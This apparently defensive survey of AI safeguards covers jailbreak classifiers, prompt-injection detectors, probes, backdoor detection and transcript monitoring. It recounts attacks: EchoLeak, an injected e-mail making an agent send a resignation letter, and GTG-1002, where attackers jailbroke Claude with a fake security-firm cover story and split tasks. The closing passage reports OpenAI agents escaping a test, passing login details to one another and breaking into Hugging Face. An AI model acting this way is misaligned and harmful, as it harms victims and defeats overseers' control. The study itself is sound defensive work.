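The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in protection. If the final version had been as weak as the older pair, a test of 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 breaches on average, and about 12% of such tests would have produced one or none. The tests differed in the Claude model guarded, the questions and the rewards. The results also depend a good deal on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that after the paid testers had found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, experts outside the reward programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

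The refusal rate of 0.050% comes from a month of real traffic, December 2025, during which the system scored exchanges without blocking them. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure is a share of conversations rather than queries. Their own measurement of the older design, 0.073%, is a fairer comparison and shows a modest improvement. At a rate of 0.05%, the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Some of those would be real attacks, so the false-alarm rate is a little lower than 0.05%.

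These figures cover only weapons of mass destruction. An operator who wants to block fraud or leaks of customer data needs another written list, with separate figures for refusals and breaches.

### A guarantee against added text

The evidence so far comes from attacks that somebody tried. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a method with a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the attacker starts from a harmful request that the filter would recognise and adds at most d tokens to confuse it.

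If the attacker can add text only at the end of a prompt, the software runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. When the added text is at most d tokens long, one version is the original request. So if the filter flags that request on its own, the software will block the prompt, however many endings an adaptive attacker tries.

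The cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a d of 20:

- text added at the end takes 21 checks;
- one unbroken block anywhere in the prompt takes 1,811 checks;
- tokens scattered freely through the prompt take more than 10^20 checks, which is impossible.

False alarms also increase, because a harmless prompt must now pass every check. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, 21 checks would wrongly block up to 2.1% of harmless prompts. The real figure would be lower because the versions overlap and the filter tends to make the same mistake on all of them.

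Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't help if the filter misses the plain request, and it doesn't cover an attacker who rewords, translates or encodes the request. Most of the attacks that caused problems for Anthropic's older classifiers used such changes. The guarantee is also of little use against prompt injection, where the added text is itself the harmful part and erasing it leaves a harmless document. Erase-and-check is a sound defence against meaningless strings added to the end of a prompt, but its drawbacks are acceptable only for that use.

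### Why prompt injection is harder to detect

A jailbreak filter can look for dangerous content, but an injected instruction may be for something ordinary, such as forwarding an invoice. Harmless documents are also full of instructions, such as the steps in a manual or a colleague's e-mailed request for a file. A detector therefore needs information about what the user wanted to distinguish injected instructions from harmless ones.

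*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea. The detector starts from an action the agent is about to take and works in two steps.

First, the software looks for the text that drove the action. It feeds the user's task, everything the agent has read and the proposed action into a small open-weight model and reads off the attention weights, which indicate how much each token of the action drew on each earlier token. It averages these weights, finds the run of ten tokens with the highest average, and cuts out that run with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It does this three times, which gives an excerpt of about 630 tokens however long the documents were. Attention is only a rough guide to what caused an action, and the wide margins make the excerpt less likely to cut an instruction in half.

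Then a second language model, the monitor, reads the excerpt along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. One rule defines an injection as text that takes control away from the original task. Another exempts instructions that the agent needs to do what the user asked. The monitor writes a short explanation and a verdict, and copies out the offending words if it finds an injection. An operator can change the rules without retraining the monitor, and staff can check the explanation against the text.

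Wang and colleagues compared AgentWatcher with five other detectors on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agents that use tools, and WASP tests agents that operate web pages. They used the attacks published with each benchmark. Where the table gives two attack figures, the second is for a stronger version of the attack.

| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | InjecAgent: attacks that succeeded | WASP: harmless tasks completed | WASP: attacks that succeeded |
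|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% / 22% | 24% / 28% | 99% | 31% |
| PromptArmor | 73% | 14% / 15% | 19% / 7% | 99% | 8% |
| DataSentinel | 70% | 14% / 13% | 21% / 25% | 42% | 10% |
| PromptGuard | 40% | 13% / 13% | 13% / 2% | 99% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 73% | 7% / 5% | 12% / 5% | 99% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6% / 8% | 15% / 3% | 8% | 13% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 1% / 0% | 4% / 1% | 99% | 2% |

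The percentages for attacks are not miss rates, because most of the attacks failed even without a detector, and on AgentDojo only 22% worked. If a detector is equally likely to miss attacks that would have worked and attacks that would have failed, GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed about a third of the attacks and AgentWatcher about one in twenty. The samples are also small. The AgentDojo figures come from 200 cases, so 1% is about two cases, and the 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

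The columns for harmless tasks matter just as much. The web agent completed 8% of its harmless tasks with PIGuard and 99% without it. PromptGuard stopped the AgentDojo agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do.

Several detectors did little to stop attacks hidden in long documents. Wang and colleagues hid instructions in government reports that a model had to summarise. The simpler of their two attacks succeeded 86% of the time with no detector, 86% with PromptGuard, 85% with PromptArmor and 80% with PIGuard. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reduced the success rate to 23% and AgentWatcher to 6%. DataSentinel reduced it to 12%, but the quality score of the summaries fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

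Most of AgentWatcher's protection seems to come from a language model that is given the user's task and reasons from rules, rather than from the first step, which shortens the text to an excerpt. When Wang and colleagues left that step out and gave the monitor the whole text, the result stayed at 6% on government reports and was also unchanged on AgentDojo. The excerpt helped somewhat on a few other tasks, such as code completion, where it cut successful attacks from 10% to 3%. Its main benefit is that the monitor has less text to process.

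Even so, one check takes 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Checking twenty actions by an agent would add almost three minutes. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running the check only before risky actions, such as running commands or opening stored passwords, so someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky.

Wang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, but only on code completion. Two automated methods that revised the injection to fool both the agent and the monitor succeeded 60% and 55% of the time without the detector, and 8% and 6% with it. Injections containing hand-written messages to the monitor succeeded in 3% to 9% of cases. These results are good, but they come from one dataset and a handful of methods. Wang and colleagues call robustness to strong adaptive attacks "highly challenging", and the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had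 also looked good until someone designed attacks for each one.

One of the rules exempts any content from a source that the user named, so if the user asks the agent to read Alice's e-mail, instructions in that e-mail don't count as injection. This prevents many false alarms, but it would also exempt instructions from an intruder who had taken over Alice's account. In a harder benchmark, the monitor raised a false alarm after a user had asked an agent to buy a set of pencils. It flagged a harmless e-mail in which a friend asked the user to buy a light bulb and pay from the friend's account, though a person might well have hesitated over that e-mail too.

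### Prompt injection in live products

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's mail and documents. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail that later caused Copilot to pass internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the researchers' e-mail got past it. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

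OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model could see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. In one test it planted an e-mail that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks but concludes that prompt injection, like online scams, "is unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". It hopes to find new attacks before others do and to make them more expensive.

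The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection to scams, because scams exploit human inattention, which training can help with, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. The objection is fair when deciding who should fix the problem, but it makes no difference to an operator, since some injections will get past any filter on either view.

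How many attacks get through depends heavily on the deployed model. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that tests many models against the same attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. These rates are for whole models, not separate detectors, but the difference between the best and worst model is larger than the difference AgentWatcher made in most of Wang and colleagues' tests. An operator with a vulnerable model may therefore gain more by replacing it than by adding a filter.

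Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia scored poorly on prompt injection, which is some reassurance that the partnership didn't get it favorable treatment.

### Outside tests of jailbreak safeguards

Developers choose their own attackers and define success themselves, so outside tests that treat every model alike are more useful for comparing models. The research non-profit FAR.AI ran one in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes testing each of four leading models with 1,500 attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Software assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and experts guided the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three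 quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks on Grok from 6% to 77%, with techniques that anyone can read about. A test with random attacks alone would have made Grok look far safer than it was.

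None of the 1,500 attacks succeeded against the two models that held, which puts the true success rate for attacks of this sort below about 0.2%. FAR.AI calls its standard deliberately modest, and it does not cover new techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says a shared test is needed because developers had usually compared a model with its own predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure.

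The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has had more success as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The effort needed was rising, though, and for questions about biological weapons it went from about 10 minutes on one model to more than seven hours on another released six months later. These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, because a skilled team with enough time can succeed where a cheap automated search fails. Similarly, outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade after the paid testers had failed to.

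iAfrica also reports from Gray Swan's tracker that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. An operator should therefore ask how many hours a safeguard survived, against whom, and whether the attackers were free to adapt.

### How serious a breach is

Counting breaches gives each one the same weight, although one may reveal a weapon design and another something that is easy to find elsewhere. The problems with having no agreed scale of severity became clear in the summer of 2026. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The US government then restricted exports of the model, and it was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the breach minor, and weaker models, including one with open weights, could find the same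 software flaws without any safeguards being bypassed.

When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a list of the harms that its cyber classifiers should and should not prevent, and proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the classifiers now have a wider safety margin, so they also block some requests that are probably but not clearly harmless.

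Gleave leads FAR.AI, an outside group that tests models for many AI companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that these companies listen to reports but dispute how severe a jailbreak is, decide alone when to fix it and don't promise to act at all.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft common scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains its four scores, each from 0 to 3:

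- Capability gain measures what an attacker can do with the jailbreak that existing tools don't already allow. A 3 means roughly the abilities of the model without safeguards.
- Capability scope measures breadth. A 0 works for one specific action, and a 3 works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
- Ease of deployment runs from a jailbreak that an expert has to steer by hand to one that a novice can use with little effort.
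- Ease of discovery runs from one that takes great expense or special access to find to one that anybody can look up.

The first two scores make up severity and the last two make up likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The Fable 5 breach would probably rate low if weaker models really could do the same.

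The scale's baseline is whatever tools exist at the time, so the same jailbreak may score 2 today and 0 in 2028 without any change to the safeguard. This makes an auditor's performance harder to track over the years, so operators should record the date and the comparison tools with each score.

The Forum is collecting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the framework ranks only successful cyber jailbreaks. It would not have graded EchoLeak, and companies that connect models to their mail and documents still lack a comparable scale for prompt injection.

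## Detectors that read a model's internal activity

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use probes. Google uses them to screen prompts for its Gemini models, and OpenAI's layered monitoring also begins with them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Probes can catch attacks that text classifiers miss, but they often fail on inputs that differ from their training examples.

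### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations, usually thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. A single activation rarely has an obvious meaning, but some combinations tend to be higher when the text is about a particular subject.

A linear probe turns such a list, h, into a score between 0 and 1:

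score = σ(w·h + c).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The constant c moves the total up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and a total of 0 becomes 0.5.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and the probe had w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and c = −0.5. For a token with activations (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding c gives 1, so the score is σ(1), or about 0.73. A token with activations (0, 1, 1) has a total of −2 and a score of about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag only the first token.

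To find w and c, the developer runs the model on texts labelled harmful or harmless and records the activations. Software then adjusts w and c in small steps to reduce a penalty, which is −ln(score) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.73 has a penalty of 0.31 if the text is harmful and 1.31 if it is harmless. The model's own weights don't change. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a few hundred labelled examples are enough.

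A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all the layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

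The software must also combine the scores of many tokens into one. Averaging them is simplest but works badly for long texts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens, each with a total of 5 before squashing, and every other token has a total of −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, so the probe flags the request, but −0.97 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, so the probe misses it.

Taking the highest score instead solves that problem but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. Developers therefore use compromises, such as averaging over short stretches of text and taking the highest average. An attention probe has additional learned weights that determine how much each token counts.

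### What Anthropic's probe adds to text classifiers

In an early experiment, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ does better, partly because of how Anthropic trained it.

Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token, before the answer is finished. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary penalty would push the paragraph's score towards 0.5, because the paragraph appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's penalty in proportion to e^z, where z is the average total over the last 16 tokens. Low-scoring tokens then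 hardly count, so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty, which suits a system that stops an answer at the first flag.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction. Its threshold was set so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that used every layer, and probes that used fewer layers did worse. The probe beat a small text classifier and almost matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that was about three times as large. The attacks came from a fixed collection, not from people adapting to the probe.

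Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe makes a more useful second auditor. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

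Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the finished two-stage system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did. This does little harm when the probe is a first stage that only passes exchanges on to the second, but an operator who let it block answers by itself would block more answers to harmless questions from chemists and biologists.

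### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including attacks buried in very large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

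The table compares several of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers asked to classify the same prompts.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
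| Probe trained and used with highest scores | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Using the highest scores fixed this but produced many more false alarms on long prompts. For further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Training on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

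The chosen probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns, nearly twice as many as Flash missed. A buyer who saw only the results for short prompts would not know about this weakness or the linear probe's failure on long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. On their main measure, which gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, Flash had a slightly lower error (2.0%) than the chosen probe (2.6%). The uncertainty is large enough that another test could reverse the order.

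The chosen probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which would produce 70,000 alerts a day on a service that receives 10 million such prompts a day. It therefore works better as a first stage. Google's cascade clears prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though again with wide uncertainty. Google used these findings when it added probes to Gemini. The experiments covered only user inputs, so they don't show how well the probes would screen the model's answers.

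### Safety-Net and hidden triggers

The probes described so far need examples of harmful text. An operator looking for a backdoor usually has none, because only the attacker knows the trigger. *SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) needs no such examples because it learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever doesn't fit.

Safety-Net combines four detectors. One measures how far a set of internal values is from its usual average, allowing for how the values normally vary together (the Mahalanobis distance). Another finds the main directions in which normal values vary and measures how much of a new case falls outside them. The other two are autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to compress and rebuild normal activity and tend to make larger errors on unfamiliar activity. Safety-Net raises an alert if any of the four does.

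Chaudhary and Barez tested it on versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with planted triggers. They report 96% to 100% accuracy, but they calculated this on harmful cases only, so it is a detection rate. The combined system's AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.87.

With these figures, Safety-Net would raise many false alarms if it were set to catch every attack. If a threshold catches every attack and flags a share f of harmless cases, the other harmless cases all score lower than every attack, so the AUROC is at least 1 − f. Catching every attack therefore means flagging at least 34% of harmless cases when the AUROC is 0.66, and at least 13% when it is 0.87. Safety-Net is not ready to screen live traffic at either rate.

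Its experiments do support using several detectors. The researchers trained the Llama-3 model to make its activity after a trigger resemble normal activity. The detection rate of one autoencoder on the model's activations fell from 100% to 17%, while the Mahalanobis detector still detected every case.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported much better results with a simpler method, linear probes, which reached an AUROC above 0.99 on models with planted backdoors. The training examples were general and contained no information about the trigger. For example, one pair asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and supplied the answers "yes" and "no". Anthropic planted these backdoors itself, so the result may not carry over to backdoors that others plant in different ways.

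### The case for and against probes

The main argument for probes is that disguising the wording of a request may not disguise what the model does with it. To answer a question written in cipher, a model has to work out what the question means, and its activations may reflect that meaning even if neither the prompt nor the answer looks harmful. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. Anthropic claims that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output.

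A probe may also learn to detect something that tends to accompany harmful text rather than the harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used in training. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the same kind of probe caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar collections, so the probes' high accuracy there is weak evidence that they had learned to recognise harm.

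The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. The probes made far fewer mistakes when the researchers also changed the form. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

Wang and colleagues used probes that read only the last token and were each trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Google's training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and its chosen probe flagged 6.7% of such questions in the test. Better training data therefore seems to help a good deal, but it doesn't remove the problem, since Google's probe still missed multi-turn attacks.

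Changing the text that the model processes can also improve detection. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it. The software reads the activations, then discards the instruction, so the user's answer stays the same. They tested the probes on attack collections left out of the training data. On a Llama model, the AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 for one collection, and the average gain across nine collections was just under 0.04. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the AUROC about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin acknowledge that the gain does not prove the probe has learned what harmfulness is.

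Another weakness is that a probe is built for one version of a model, whereas a text classifier can be used on the next version unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes after updating two small open-weight models in twelve ways. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory rarely did the probes much harm, but fine-tuning lowered their AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal data degraded most.

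A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger drop in the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. Across all the updates, the median AUROC of probes for harmful prompts fell by only 0.024, but their median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. An operator who doesn't retest the probe after an update may not notice that it detects fewer harmful prompts.

An operator can repair the detector with fairly little effort by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and calculating how to convert the new activations into the old form. This worked in all 111 cases where Duan found a repair necessary, though he counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. Other evidence on updates is mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026)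 reports losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 after one small model was trained further to refuse requests. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes carried over to models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. An operator should therefore retest after every fine-tuning but may not always have to refit.

Probes can also lose accuracy when an attacker chooses inputs to make them fail. Kramár and colleagues say their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

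### Who can use a probe

Fitting a probe requires access to the model's activations, which in practice means having the weights and running the model. The developer can do this, and so can anyone who hosts an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen. A customer of a closed model receives only text and has to rely on whatever probes the developer runs.

Those probes may not cover the customer's risks. Anthropic's probe is designed to detect help with weapons of mass destruction and Google's to detect help with cyberattacks, so neither is designed to detect an e-mail containing instructions for an office assistant to forward invoices to a stranger. The customer could run the same e-mail through a small open-weight model and fit a probe to that model's internal activity. The customer would then have to pay to run a second model, and the probe would measure how that model processes the e-mail,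 which may differ from how the assistant processes it.

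## Reviewing whole tasks and accounts

The detectors described so far judge one prompt, one answer or one action at a time. Someone who divides a harmful job into pieces that each look ordinary may get past all of them. To find such an attack, an auditor has to read the record of a whole task, and sometimes everything an account has done over several days.

### Why a sequence is better evidence than its steps

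Suppose someone asks a coding agent to list the services running on a company's network, then to identify which services have known flaws, later to check whether some passwords still work, and finally to sort a customer table by value. Together, the four requests look like a break-in, even though administrators make each of them every day.

Weak signs of an attack can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each step is 1.5 times as likely to occur in an attack as in honest work, and attacks make up 1 in 100,000 cases. After one such step, the probability of an attack is 0.0015%. If the steps are independent, their ratios multiply, so the probability rises to about 3% after 20 steps and about 66% after 30. If an attacker splits the 30 steps evenly across three accounts, the probability for each account alone is below 0.1%. Linking accounts, for example by a shared payment card or a shared target,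 can therefore make attacks much easier to detect.

The steps in a real task are not independent, though. In penetration testing, a company hires a security firm to break into its network and report the weaknesses. An honest tester takes much the same steps as a criminal hacker, in the same order, so once an auditor has established that a customer does this kind of work, further steps add little evidence about whether the customer is malicious. Only the tester has the network owner's permission, but the transcript may contain only the customer's claim to have it.

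Long tasks also bring out misbehaviour that nobody induced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, added monitoring of whole task records and then restored limited access. A test set of short tasks would probably be just as poor a guide to manipulation that takes hours.

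### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of outside manipulation spread over many steps. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. To jailbreak Claude, the attackers told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one technical task at a time and left out the wider purpose, so each task looked legitimate on its own.

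The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the attackers spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

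The cover story worked until, according to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". The company doesn't say which signal led to the detection, but it cites two features of the traffic as evidence that Claude was working largely by itself. At its peak, the activity ran at several operations per second, faster than any person could type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files. Both features are easy to measure from an account's totals without reading any text, and neither would show up in a single request.

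Anthropic investigated for ten days after the alarm, banning accounts as it found them, warning the affected organisations and working with the authorities. It doesn't say when the campaign started, so nobody outside the company can work out how long it went undetected.

Much of the rest is also hard to check. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical evidence for blaming a Chinese group, and the 80% to 90% is its own estimate. It can see only how people use Claude, so any work the attackers did with other models is missing. The report can't provide a detection rate, because it leaves out campaigns that nobody noticed. The case does show that the attackers got past the safeguards on individual requests for long enough to break into several organisations. Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks and prototyping early-warning tools, but gave no test results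 for them. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data, although the same model had overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them.

### From the record to a human responder

Transcript review works in stages to save computing, like the cascades that screen single exchanges. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes such a system. OpenAI built it to catch agents that, with no outsider involved, deceive, act without permission or cheat in tests. An operator could use the same stages to look for manipulation.

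The process starts with a record of what the agent read and wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. For its own models, OpenAI also has the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so during a long task an agent summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The record has to keep the original text because the summary may leave out a web page that contained a hostile instruction.

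Probes do the first screening. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI tunes them to catch as many risks as possible and accepts some false alarms. It also sends the next stage a random sample of the activity that the probes didn't flag. This gives OpenAI some idea of what the probes miss.

A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It should have the same context the agent had when it acted. Forwarding an invoice, for example, is suspicious only if the employee didn't ask for it.

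If the reviewer flags the case, an auditing agent investigates it. OpenAI's auditing agent can read the audited agent's earlier transcripts, find out what a test was for, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of auditing agent, one to look for incidents that someone should stop and another to look for behaviour worth studying. An operator worried about manipulation mainly needs the first kind.

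NDTV Profit reports that, for sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and information about past incidents. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. Urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the agent's work automatically.

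The version that monitors outside use of OpenAI's most capable models doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation for the user to review and can send alerts to a business customer's security team. Business customers therefore need someone to receive those alerts and act on them.

OpenAI has published few figures on how well these reviews work. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier version of the monitor, from March 2026, which had reviewed tens of millions of coding tasks in about five months. It sent people around 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and none reached the highest level. At about seven a day, the alerts were few enough for staff to read properly, but these figures don't show what the monitor missed.

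OpenAI had said that this monitor flagged everything employees had noticed and reported themselves. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI*, a commenter called this "a pretty low bar" and asked how the monitor would do against attacks designed to evade it. Someone apparently from OpenAI replied that the model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect the planning. That answer is reasonable for a model that misbehaves by itself, but not for manipulation, because an outsider can plan the attack where no monitor has access.

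Detection also depends on the reviewer model. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on Terra or Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. It gives no detection rates for any of the three.

### How OpenAI missed its own agents

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was agent misbehaviour rather than manipulation, because no outsider induced it. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills and went looking for the answers online. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

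The agents had separate tasks but left messages for one another in a shared software package repository. In the first message, during a training run in May, an agent asked whether anyone had a certain file. By July, agents were posting login details there for others to use. As with GTG-1002, someone who read only one transcript would have seen a small part of the operation.

Totals across many transcripts would have revealed more. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board. This suggests that agents turned to forbidden methods mostly when a task was too hard or impossible.

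OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using a message board in late June |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scan to the hacking test and the message board, but advised that the test could continue |
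| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the package store unavailable | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, shut it down and made fixes; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
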